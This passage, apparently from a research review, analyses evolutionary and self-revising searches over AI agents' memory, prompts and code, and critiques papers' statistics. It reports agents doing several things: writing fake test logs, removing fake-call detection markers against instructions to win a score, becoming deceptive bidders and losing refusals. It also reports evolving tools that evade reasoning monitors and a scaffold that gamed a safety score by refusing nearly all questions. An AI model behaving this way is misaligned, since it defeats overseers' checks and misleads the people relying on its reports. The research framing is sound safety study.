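If the score has dropped by more than $\tau$ (one point), the program reverts to the best configuration so far, $\theta^*$. If the score has barely moved for two rounds, it makes a random change $\eta$ to explore. Otherwise it applies the model's proposal and clamps each value to its allowed range. The formula doesn't clamp the random changes, although the paper's text says the program clamps every value.

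The search follows a single line of descent, with one new variant per round and no crossover. The published stopping rule conflicts with the update because it ends the search as soon as a round improves the score by less than half a point, before the program can try a reverted configuration or explore. The reported run continued after two rounds in which the score fell, so the code must not follow the published rule.

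Liu and colleagues tested EvolveMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long, multi-session conversations. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The formula is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

One question was what Melanie and her family did while camping. The correct answer was that they explored nature, roasted marshmallows and went on a hike. The starting configuration found a note about a different trip and answered that they had watched a meteor shower, which scored zero. With search by meaning added, it found the right trip but still included the meteor shower, and scored 0.44. The next change gave more weight to people and places. It made this answer perfect but lowered the score across the conversation's questions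 by 5.4 points, so the program reverted it. The following answer lacked only the word "and", which reduced its score to 0.94. The diagnosing model then proposed an answer style that restored the word. The search was therefore partly optimizing for the wording of the reference answers.

Across the whole benchmark, F1 rose from 30.5 to 54.3 percent in seven rounds. It was 38.1 percent after five rounds, so about two thirds of the gain came in the last two rounds. The sixth round added separate instructions for different kinds of inference question. The seventh added a second model call to check answers and a "hyperparameter sweep". The sweep is not one of the three updates in the formula.

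### Settings outside the list

Liu and colleagues say the diagnosing model can also add settings outside the original list. Its instructions describe general failures, such as retrieving notes about the wrong person, so it can respond with a new kind of setting and adjust it in later rounds. They credit the model with discovering three: searching again without people's names, splitting questions into parts, and checking answers.

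The diagnosis prompt casts doubt on this. It requires every proposed setting to match an existing field name exactly, explicitly recommends the name-free search and the answer check, and lists useful switches that are still off. The model seems to have chosen when to turn on features that people had already programmed. The difference matters for oversight because clamping can limit a setting only if someone has given it a range. A search that could add settings would need a rule for settings nobody had anticipated.

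The ablations are also hard to reconcile. Replacing the diagnosing model with random changes lowered F1 to 44.7 percent, which suggests that reading the failures helped. But removing "self-evolution" lowered it only to 52.3 percent. A version that stayed at the starting configuration would have scored 30.5 percent, so this one must have started with many of the useful features on. The checks on how the system writes its notes mattered more than any setting the search could change. They are a fixed part of the design, and removing them lowered F1 to 31.1 percent.

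The 54.3 percent score was measured on questions whose correct answers the diagnosing model could read during the search. The closest thing to a held-out test was a trial of the same configuration on another benchmark, MemBench, where it also scored 54.3 percent. Two simpler memory systems scored 57.1 percent on MemBench, and the paper gives no MemBench score for the starting configuration, so the trial doesn't show that evolution improved performance on new material.

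F1 also discourages an agent from admitting it doesn't know. "Unknown" usually scores zero, while a guess may share a few words with the reference answer. Several of EvolveMem's answer prompts forbid "unknown", and its answer check replaces any "unknown" with the most likely answer from the notes. This is a sensible way to raise F1, but it could be dangerous in an assistant that people ask about their medication.

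### MAPE: evolving the whole memory program

In *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026) present MAPE, a system that evolves Python programs that build a memory from past conversations, retrieve from it, and compose the results. The build stage handles storing, consolidating and forgetting. The search can change everything except the answering model and its prompt.

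The search starts from a program that stores nothing and, when cost counts as well as accuracy, a second program that gives the model the whole conversation history. At each of 20 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 reads an archive of earlier programs and their results, chooses one or more parents, and writes a new program with a hypothesis about why it should do better. MAPE runs a quick test, allows up to two repairs, and then scores the program on the full search set, which for LoCoMo is 233 questions about two conversations. A second agent compares the result with the hypothesis and records what went wrong. Every scored program stays in the archive, including poor ones.

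A child with several parents can combine their ideas, but there is no separate crossover step. Ding and colleagues don't test whether having more than one parent helps.

For a conversation history with $n$ questions, the cost per 1,000 questions is

$$C = \frac{1000}{n}\sum_s \left(p^{\text{in}}T_s^{\text{in}} + p^{\text{out}}T_s^{\text{out}} + p^{\text{emb}}T_s^{\text{emb}}\right).$$

The sum covers the build, retrieve, compose and answer stages. Each $T$ is a number of tokens (read by a language model, written by it, or converted into numbers for similarity search), and each $p$ is the price per token. The system builds a memory once, so the build cost per question is low if there are many questions about the same history. The formula leaves out storage, local computation and the cost of the search itself.

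The table compares the chosen programs with simply giving the model the whole history. Costs are per 1,000 questions.

| Test and answering model | Whole history | Accuracy-only search | Accuracy-and-cost search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1 mini | 80.87%, $12.54 | 87.94%, $7.21 | 85.18%, $2.03 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen3-30B | 70.01%, $7.07 | 78.58%, $3.47 | 81.33%, $1.14 |
| LongMemEval, Qwen3-30B | 59.75%, $22.27 | 77.00%, $52.84 | 72.25%, $5.76 |

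A language model judged whether each answer was correct, so these percentages are not comparable with EvolveMem's F1 scores.

With GPT-4.1 mini, counting cost during the search lowered the cost by 72 percent and accuracy by less than three points. The accuracy-only searches tended to keep adding steps. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with a separate history for each question, the accuracy-only search added note-writing for every session at step 13, which raised the cost about sixfold for a small gain. The accuracy-and-cost search on the same benchmark ended with a program that builds the memory without model calls and finds old conversations by keyword. Each objective had only one search on LongMemEval and three on LoCoMo, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

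The second row uses the same evolved programs as the first, but with Qwen as the answering model and no further search. The two programs' ranking reverses, mainly because of questions about dates. The accuracy-only program attaches the conversation's date to phrases like "last week" and leaves the calculation to the answering model. Qwen often skipped it, and in 134 of 145 wrong answers about dates it gave the conversation's date instead of the event's. The other program calculates the event's date before the model sees it. A search that uses a single answering model doesn't show which parts of a design rely on that model's strengths.

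### People made the final selection

After the LoCoMo searches, Ding and colleagues froze a shortlist of programs and tested them on 1,307 questions about eight other conversations. For the accuracy-only search, the shortlist had about five programs from each of three runs. The researchers then read the code and excluded programs that would be impractical with long histories, such as those that had a model read the entire history for each question. They chose the remaining program with the highest accuracy on the 1,307 questions.

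The search could therefore give high scores to designs that nobody would want to deploy. People caught these designs by reading a short list of programs. Reading every program in a much larger search would be harder.

Choosing the winner on the evaluation questions also inflates its score slightly. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so taking the best of 15 similar programs might add a point or two. That is much less than the winner's seven-point lead over giving the model the whole history.

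The winning programs all classify the user's question and compose the evidence accordingly. One of them, for example, answers a question about how often something happened by listing the matching events and counting them in code. This program's compose stage is also useful outside the program in which it evolved. When Ding and colleagues added it to five memory systems designed by people, accuracy on LongMemEval rose in all five, by 2.75 to 9.25 points.

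### What other memory searches can change

*MemEvolve* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides a memory system into four modules, which encode experience, store it, retrieve it, and manage it through consolidation and forgetting. It calls the four together a "genotype", and a language model can rewrite any of them. The paper mentions recombining designs, but its experiments ran for three rounds, each of which kept one parent and made three descendants from it.

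*MemEvolve* ranks designs by Pareto front on performance, cost and delay, then by performance within each front. With only one survivor, cost and delay can only break ties in performance, because a design that outperforms all the others is always on the first front. This fits the results on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for assistants, where the evolved memory raised accuracy from 69.1 to 73.3 percent and the average time per task from 505 to 693 seconds.

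*M★* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves a separate memory program for each type of task. The search can change the format of the notes, the code that reads and writes them, and the instructions that tell the agent how to use them. It keeps a population of programs and mutates one parent at a time, without crossover. A program that scores 0.10 higher than another is about twice as likely to become a parent.

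Keeping a population of programs seems to help. On LoCoMo, F1 fell from 0.459 to 0.318 when the search always changed the current best program instead. But the benefit of the population itself is probably smaller than that drop, because five repeats of the full search averaged 0.421, with a standard deviation of 0.042, and the version without a population also started from one empty program instead of three working ones.

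Pan and colleagues also report signs of reward hacking. Language models graded the health, legal and finance tasks and tended to score long answers higher. The evolved programs contained instructions for the agent to write long answers. The best program for legal tasks also contained 89 strings that appear in the dataset.

*MemCodex* (Wang and Liu, 2026) allows much smaller changes. Its memory has layers for raw conversations, summaries, relationships and skills. Each child differs from its parent in one method of one layer, or in having one layer switched on or off, so the lineage shows which edit produced each result. A child enters the archive only if it uses no more tokens than its parent and is no less accurate. It must also either use fewer tokens or pass a statistical test showing that its gain in accuracy is unlikely to be luck.

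With this test, between 53 and 78 percent of the improvement on the search questions carried over to test questions. When the search accepted every valid child, only 10 to 24 percent carried over, although scores on the search questions were higher. Many of the searches described so far have no such test, so some of their reported gains may be luck of this kind.

### Why the winners keep raw conversations

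All four of MAPE's chosen programs keep the original conversations and retrieve passages from them. The accuracy-only search on LongMemEval found a program that keeps both raw conversations and notes, and Ding and colleagues used it to test how much the raw passages help. When they hid these passages from the answering model, accuracy fell by 6.5 points on LongMemEval and 12.2 points on LoCoMo. The largest drop on LongMemEval, from 93 to 73 percent, was on questions about what the assistant had said. Notes can leave out details that later questions need, because nobody knows in advance which details those will be.

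The benefit is clear, but selection may not be the only reason for the pattern. The same language model proposed all the programs, and it may tend to keep raw text. Counting how many rejected programs also kept raw text would help separate the two explanations.

MAPE scores accuracy and, in some runs, token use. Neither score accounts for privacy, deletion or storage, so a program is not penalized for keeping every conversation forever. Deleting old conversations can improve its score only if that happens to help retrieval or save tokens. A search like this will therefore tend to produce agents that keep everything users tell them, even if nobody chose that policy. This conclusion is an inference from the scoring rules, not a finding of the paper.

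A small privacy penalty might not change the outcome. The score could be accuracy minus a penalty $\mu$ for any program that keeps raw conversations. If deleting them lowered accuracy as much as hiding them did in the LoCoMo test, selection would favour deletion only when $\mu$ was more than about 12 points. Whoever set $\mu$ would have to decide openly how much accuracy to give up for a user's privacy.

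The tests don't reward forgetting either. In LongMemEval's questions about facts that have changed, the judge accepts an answer that includes the old fact as long as it also gives the new one, so a program can keep outdated information and still get full marks. Accumulated memories can also make an agent's behaviour worse, which these scores wouldn't show unless accuracy fell too.

In *EvoDisco*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose when to compress, split, link or reorder its memories, using a score that includes a penalty based partly on the number of stored items. EvoDisco's method changes the contents of memory rather than the agent's settings, but a similar penalty could be added to MAPE's score. It would favour smaller memories but treat a medical diagnosis the same as a favourite restaurant. Pan and colleagues, who list private information among the risks of better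 memory, recommend collecting less data, keeping logs and having people review deployments.

MemCodex's designers set a rule that raw conversations must be kept. The program can add to the raw record but never change it, and automatic checks reject any variant that breaks the rule. Every summary or skill also records exactly which parts of the conversation it came from. That would make it easier to honour a user's deletion request, because the operator could find everything derived from a conversation. But the operator would first have to relax the rule against changing the raw record.

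The same approach could enforce deletion. If the database outside the evolved program erased conversations after 30 days, along with everything derived from them, no variant could keep them longer. The search would then have to look for designs that work well without the older conversations.

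## 2025 to 2026: what agents selected for performance came to do

A search that scores only performance can still change how often an agent asks permission, refuses a harmful request or tells the truth. Several groups began measuring these changes in 2025. Most of them studied a single agent that revises itself, so the results are weaker evidence about evolving populations than the papers' titles suggest.

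### How a trait nobody scores can change

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price worked out in the early 1970s, splits the change in a trait from one generation to the next into two parts. If $z$ is the value of the trait in a variant, $w$ is its number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference between its offspring and itself, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w},$$

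where $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the population's average and $\bar w$ is the average number of offspring. The first term is the effect of selection. It is negative if variants with more of the trait tend to leave fewer offspring, whether or not the trait is part of the score. The second term is the effect of differences between parents and children, such as those from biased mutation.

Suppose four variants of an agent ask permission before 100, 80, 60 and 40 percent of their risky actions, an average of 70 percent. The score counts only finished tasks, and asking takes time, so they leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. If the offspring are exact copies, the next generation asks in 80, 60, 40 and 40 percent of cases, an average of 55. In the equation, $\bar w$ is 1, the second term is zero, and the covariance is

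$$\frac{0 \times 100 + 1 \times 80 + 1 \times 60 + 2 \times 40}{4} - 1 \times 70 = -15.$$

A language model that writes the offspring's prompts might tend to add cautious wording, so that each child asks 10 percentage points more often than its parent. The second term is then +10, and the average falls only to 65 percent. If the model instead tends to cut such wording, so that each child asks 10 points less often, the average falls to 45 percent. Someone who sees only the averages can't tell how much of the change came from selection.

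The equation only describes the change, so it doesn't explain why the variants that asked most left the fewest offspring. With four variants, that pattern could easily be due to chance. The covariance can also be positive. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved coding agents in *Harmony Harness* and found that when they scored only whether the agents' code worked, its security also improved slightly.

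### A market that charges for tokens

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a population of 20 agents that all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answers the same arithmetic question, which involves multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers are free, but each token of output costs 1.

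An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt. The model then writes a replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, which is mutation without crossover. The agents have no memory, never see the payment rule and get no feedback, so they can't adapt deliberately. In the token market, an agent that uses 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, loses 209 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round.

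In a third condition, without payments, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with mutated copies of random survivors. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

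The model's rewriting seems to have made the agents more thorough even without selection, although the rise from 38 to 67 percent isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the effect is real, the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation had opposite signs in the token market, and selection was still strong enough to push accuracy down to 10 percent.

Accuracy collapsed because working carefully takes tokens. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,751 agents. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this link. The experiment therefore shows that an unscored trait can collapse, but not how often traits such as honesty depend on something that is scored.

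Selection also made the populations much less varied. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection. Other parts of that founder's prompt could spread along with the traits that selection favoured, like the hitch-hiking genes in Axelrod's runs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with benchmark tests. The search starts with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the search picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds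 it to its own code.

A child agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agents can't change the rules for the archive or for choosing parents. Each child has one parent, so the search uses selection and mutation but not crossover.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised it from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. The search used the same SWE-bench tasks to compare agents, so some of the gain there may be luck. But the agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its evolution. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score less, from 20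 to 24.5 percent.

The researchers noticed that the model sometimes wrote a fake record of running tests, with passing results, instead of running them when its context grew long. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the project, describes this as reward hacking. That seems too strong, because a fake log doesn't make a benchmark's own tests pass. The log did mislead the agent about its own work, because it became part of the context for later steps.

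The clear case of reward hacking came from a separate run of 150 iterations, which scored agents on avoiding these fake tool calls. The starting agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a call, and the agent lost points. One evolved agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by getting better at detecting and removing fake calls. Another got a perfect score after only two changes in its lineage. It had stopped recording the markers, against explicit instructions, so the model had no markers to copy and fake calls could no longer be detected.

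A search that kept only the highest score would have chosen this agent over the one that had made real progress. The change also looked like harmless tidying, with a comment in the new code that read "Use structured format instead of text markers". The researchers found the problem through the lineage record, helped by already knowing what the markers were for. They had hidden the scoring code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that such hacking was more frequent when they left it visible.

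Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the ordinary coding runs. They describe monitoring performance and code changes but do not mention testing whether the evolved agents still refused harmful requests.

One successful cheat can do more damage in a population than in a single lineage. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a variant with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread its exploit through the population. Giving the mutating model more information also gives it more ways to cheat. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the model that improves an agent can see the expected answers. These help it diagnose failures, but it could also pass them on to the agent.

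### Misevolution in memory and workflows

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term misevolution and tested for it in model weights, memory, tools and workflows. In one memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Adding these strategies to its prompt cut its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful code, from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies added, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

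In this test, an agent added to its notes, with no selection among variants. The test compared only an empty memory with a full one, so it can't show whether the agent's own experience mattered or whether any long text about fixing code makes the model less likely to refuse. Testing a third agent with coding advice that someone else had written would show which. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent, still far below its starting level.

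For a second memory test, the researchers wrote 40 case histories in which a bad shortcut had repeatedly earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had received good feedback for reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. Seven leading models behaved unsafely in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and never without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the test shows that models follow such shortcuts when they find them in memory, but not that agents would develop them.

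A simulation of a customer-service agent comes closer to that. The agent's behaviour on ten test questions remained stable for more than 50 rounds of conversations, so an audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but it suddenly became much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then began treating refunds as a way to get good ratings.

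The workflow test did involve selection. AFlow, the tree search that Ebrahimi and colleagues used as a comparison, spent 20 iterations improving an agent's workflow for programming exercises. The original agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, was already far from safe. It refused 36.3 percent of harmful requests, and 54.4 percent succeeded. After the search, the agent refused 5.6 percent, and 83.1 percent succeeded.

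The winning workflow generates three answers independently and picks one. Shao and colleagues found that the picking step favoured detailed answers, so it could choose fully working malicious code over a harmless simulation. The number of attempts may also matter. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363 and the workflow refuses only when all three do, the refusal rate is $0.363^3 \approx 0.048$, close to the 5.6 percent they measured. Real attempts at the same request would tend to agree, especially at the low temperature used here, so the number of attempts probably isn't the whole explanation. But the calculation shows how a standard way to improve accuracy can remove refusals even when no step looks unsafe.

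Shao and colleagues also found that after agents made a tool for one task, they handled a similar second task insecurely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. That rate alone doesn't measure the effect of evolution, because agents writing new code for the second task might make the same mistakes.

### One round of reflection on losing a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that deception emerges among competing agents as an evolutionarily stable strategy. In each of their 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges $6,500. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with the true figures.

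After a session, one of the bidders reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions. It does this only once. The researchers tested six models three times each. The table gives averages over the six models when the instructions didn't mention deception.

| Measure | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Statements with a false claim | 48% | 63% |

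Agents made false claims in 84 to 94 percent of sessions, depending on the model, before they had revised anything. The update therefore didn't create the deception, but deception became more frequent in all six models after the update.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, no rare alternative can do better. If $E(a, b)$ is the payoff to strategy $a$ against strategy $b$, deception $D$ is stable against honesty $H$ when $E(D, D) > E(H, D)$, or when those are equal and $E(D, H) > E(H, H)$. Testing this would mean putting a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers and seeing which kind spread. Ying and colleagues' design can't establish stability because it had no population or reproduction, and only one of the two bidders changed.

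Some agents were advised during reflection not to lie. They also won often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But about 40 percent of the advised agents' statements still contained false claims, so their results don't show how well honest agents would do.

The size of the change is doubtful too. The "before" figures are the same as the paper's results for sessions in which each bidder makes a single statement. With one statement per bidder, the share of sessions with a false claim must equal the share of statements with one, but for Qwen the paper reports 88 percent of sessions and 52 percent of statements. The client is also instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, but the bidders' win rates in these sessions never add up to more than 16 percent.

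It is still plausible that a model that already misstates its abilities will respond to a loss by doing so more often, at least in a game like this one, where the client can't check any claim and no bidder suffers later for missing a deadline. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their arena may not capture the effects of reputation, which could make lying much less profitable.

### Useful habits in the wrong place

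The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that evidence of harmful memories and successful attacks doesn't show how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of drift in a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, finances and health records. The assistant does ordinary tasks, gets feedback on whether it completed them, and can revise one part of itself (its standing instructions, memory rules or tools). The researchers then switch off revision and give it tasks in which its new habits may be inappropriate.

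One assistant, for example, revised a tool that had hidden private details by default so that it hid them only on request. Others turned a useful shortcut into a rule for all future tasks. Each assistant revised itself in a single lineage, without competing variants.

Across three models, the revised assistants completed 47.2 percent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for assistants that hadn't revised themselves. The revised assistants also failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9 percent), while the unrevised ones failed none. But that zero is largely due to how the researchers chose the tests: they started with ones that the unrevised assistant passed, then rewrote them up to five times to find versions that only the revised one failed.

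A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that the search tried. Revised assistants failed 1,105 of the 3,435 versions, or 32.2 percent, and unrevised ones failed 833, or 24.3 percent. In 514 cases only the revised assistant failed, and in 242 cases only the unrevised one did. Self-revision still appears to raise the failure rate, but by about 8 percentage points instead of 44. Even 8 points may be too high, because the search was rewriting the tests to make the revised assistant fail. The paper's very small p-values were calculated as if rewrites of the same test were independent evidence.

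In the 720 selected tests, assistants that could revise their tools failed most often, in 55.8 percent of cases, compared with 38.8 percent for those that could revise their standing instructions and 37.1 percent for those that could revise their memory. Assistants that revised their tools were also the hardest to monitor. A system that read the Kimi K2.5 assistants' reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9 percent) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. When the assistants had revised their tools, it caught only 54.8 percent of the harmful outputs, because the fault could be in the tool while the reasoning looked normal.

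### Why unsafe changes persist

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens after new tests expose a failure. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. The original program checks permission on every request. A model can edit it to make fewer checks by storing the answer and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The edited program still passes all the original tests.

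After four generations, the researchers introduced delegated permission, which someone else can revoke without changing that version number. A program that relies on stored answers then keeps acting on revoked permission. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 24 of the 72 programs by then, and 22 of those 24 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the founders stayed correct.

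A second experiment used archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary search. When the search ranked programs by their old scores, an unsafe program stayed in use through 100 iterations in 22 of 48 histories, although each of those archives also contained a correct program. This differs from reward hacking because the scores were accurate when the search recorded them.

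Scoring the archived programs again with the new tests solved most of the problem. After 60 edits, the program in use passed those tests in all 48 histories, though in three it was unsafe on new combinations of events. Rechecking only the programs the search used as parents didn't help, because an unsafe program could remain in use without being a parent. McAndrews's search scores even its elite genomes on fresh problems each generation, which would give some protection if those problems covered the change.

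Failures can also persist when the permission rules stay the same. Some searches keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails the tests, even if the current program failed them too. Starting from 42 unsafe programs, the search kept the unsafe program six times with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and eight times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Returning to the founder always restored safety because the founder was correct. When another change made every stored program invalid, the only safe option was to pause until an editor produced a program that passed.

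Whether unsafe programs became safe again depended on which version the model edited. Three other models each started from unsafe programs, 42 in all. After six generations of editing the unsafe version, 14 programs were still unsafe, compared with one when the models edited the founder. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs either way. Editing the founder may have helped because it removes the faulty shortcut, so the model doesn't have to recognise it.

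In a longer experiment, the researchers preserved safety without giving up optimisation, either by running the full tests from the start or by going back to an earlier program that passed the current tests. With both methods, the final programs were fully correct and cost at least 43 percent less to run than the founders, not counting the cost of the tests. But all these experiments began with a correct founder and had reliable tests. A developer whose first agent already has safety flaws has no safe earlier version to go back to.

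### From one lineage to a population with crossover

These studies used different parts of the evolutionary method.

| Study | What changed | Selection among variants | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | Population of 20 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' own code | Archive | No |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Stored notes | None | No |
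| Shao and colleagues, workflow | Steps for producing answers | Tree search | No |
| Ying and colleagues | Instructions | None | No |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | None | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, permission programs | Code for checking permission | Archive, or current program against two children | Not tested |

The nearest thing to a direct test of crossover is AgentBreeder's run scored on capability alone.

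When a single agent revises itself, each parent leaves exactly one child. Every $w$ is the same, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from the second term. The bidding, SEABench and memory results therefore suggest how self-revision shifts behaviour, but not whether selection would favour the agents that shifted most. Selection could add to the shift, or it could reverse it, as it did in the token market when it overcame the apparent bias towards accuracy.

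Some of the findings should also apply to populations because they don't depend on how many parents a variant has. An archive with outdated scores can keep an unsafe program in use whatever its ancestry. Choosing among three attempts can remove refusals whether a tree search or a genetic algorithm added the extra attempts.

Crossover could create new failures by combining settings that are safe separately but not together. Suppose two parents are both safe: parent A stores permission decisions and works with a service where permissions never change, while parent B handles delegated permissions and checks every request. If each child inherits each of the two settings from a randomly chosen parent, a quarter of the children will store decisions and handle delegated permissions, so they may act on permission that someone has revoked. These children are cheaper to run than B, so a score that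 includes cost could favour them.

Crossover could also limit the spread of harmful settings. Without it, a harmful sentence in a successful prompt stays with the useful ones until a mutation removes it, and the whole prompt can spread through the whole population. Crossover can produce children that inherit only the useful sentences, but selection will favor those children only if the harmful sentence lowers the score.

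The source of a failure would also be harder to identify. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that the problem was inherited, because the same language model may have made the same mistake in each. Researchers would have to trace the changes and test the descendants separately.

Researchers could use lineage records to make a first measurement of selection's effect on safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers committed to releasing their complete archive, with every change and log. Running the archived agents on a fixed set of safety tests would give each agent's safety score, $z$, and the lineage would give its number of children, $w$. Researchers could then calculate both terms of the Price equation for a search that scored only performance. They could do the same for a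 search with crossover by giving each parent half the credit for a child.

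## 2025 to 2026: scoring safety during the search

An obvious remedy for misevolution is to score safety as well as performance. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) did this in a full evolutionary search, with a population, mutation and crossover. The search produced much safer agents, but also one that earned its safety score by refusing to answer. Three systems from September to November 2026 use other selection rules and, in some cases, better tests, but none uses crossover.

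### One Pareto front per cluster

AgentBreeder evolves scaffolds written as Python programs, which often combine several agents. The search starts with the same seven handwritten designs as ADAS, including one that assigns expert roles. The agents in each scaffold run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the new scaffolds.

In each generation, the program scores the new scaffolds and then sorts the whole population into clusters of similar designs. It judges similarity with a text-embedding model, which turns each scaffold's name and code into 12 numbers. Each cluster has its own Pareto front, and the program picks parents from these fronts, so a scaffold can become a parent even if one in another cluster beats it on every score.

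The clusters should keep the population varied, but similarity in code predicts similarity in behaviour poorly. Yu and colleagues applied another measure of code difference to 31 evolved harnesses and found that the difference in code between two harnesses had a correlation of only 0.03 with the difference in their scores.

Claude writes ten children per generation. Rosser and Foerster made mutation twice as likely as crossover, so about a third of the children have two parents. They chose this ratio because they found that the search converged faster with it. For a mutation, the program picks one instruction at random from a handwritten list. One such instruction is to change an agent's role from proponent to sceptic. For a crossover, Claude reads both parents' code and combines them into a new program.

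The search has three modes. The first rewards capability and safety, the second rewards capability alone, and the third rewards capability and unsafe answers. Only the first mode adds safety instructions to the list of mutations. Of these seven instructions, one adds an agent that oversees ethics, and another makes the scaffold return a default answer when it detects something harmful.

The safety test consists of harmful requests from a public benchmark, reworded to get past a model's safeguards. A language model judges the answers against principles published by Anthropic. The search tests each scaffold on 100 of these requests, and the final scores for this mode come from 250 held-out ones.

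### Safer agents, and one that refused

Rosser and Foerster ran the safety-seeking mode three times, for 20 generations each, using a different capability test in each run. DROP tests reading comprehension, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The three runs produced 600 scaffolds for about $600.

All scores are out of 100. The safest seed scored 40.8 on safety, and all the seeds scored between 85 and 88 on helpfulness. The table shows five of the evolved scaffolds.

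| Evolved scaffold | Capability (best seed) | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, selected | 62.0 (78.0) | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| DROP, most capable | 79.0 (78.0) | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| MMLU, selected | 84.0 (81.6) | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA, selected | 36.8 (32.4) | 49.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA, safest | 31.2 (32.4) | 95.2 | 49.6 |

The paper's headline figure is an average safety improvement of 79.4 percent relative to the best seed, or 32 points on average. Rosser and Foerster also say the search maintained or improved capability, but the scaffold they selected in the DROP run scored 16 points below the best seed. They could have chosen a scaffold from the same run that slightly beat every seed on all three measures, but it was 40 points less safe than the one they selected.

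The scaffold that scored 95.2 is a clear case of reward hacking. The safety test rewards refusing harmful requests, so a scaffold can raise its score by refusing nearly everything. Rosser and Foerster report that some scaffolds gave a stock refusal to any question outside their field. This barely lowered their scores on the capability test, which required single-letter answers, while the safety test required longer ones. A scaffold could therefore distinguish between the tests, much as Ofria's organisms did when they stopped copying themselves in the test environment.

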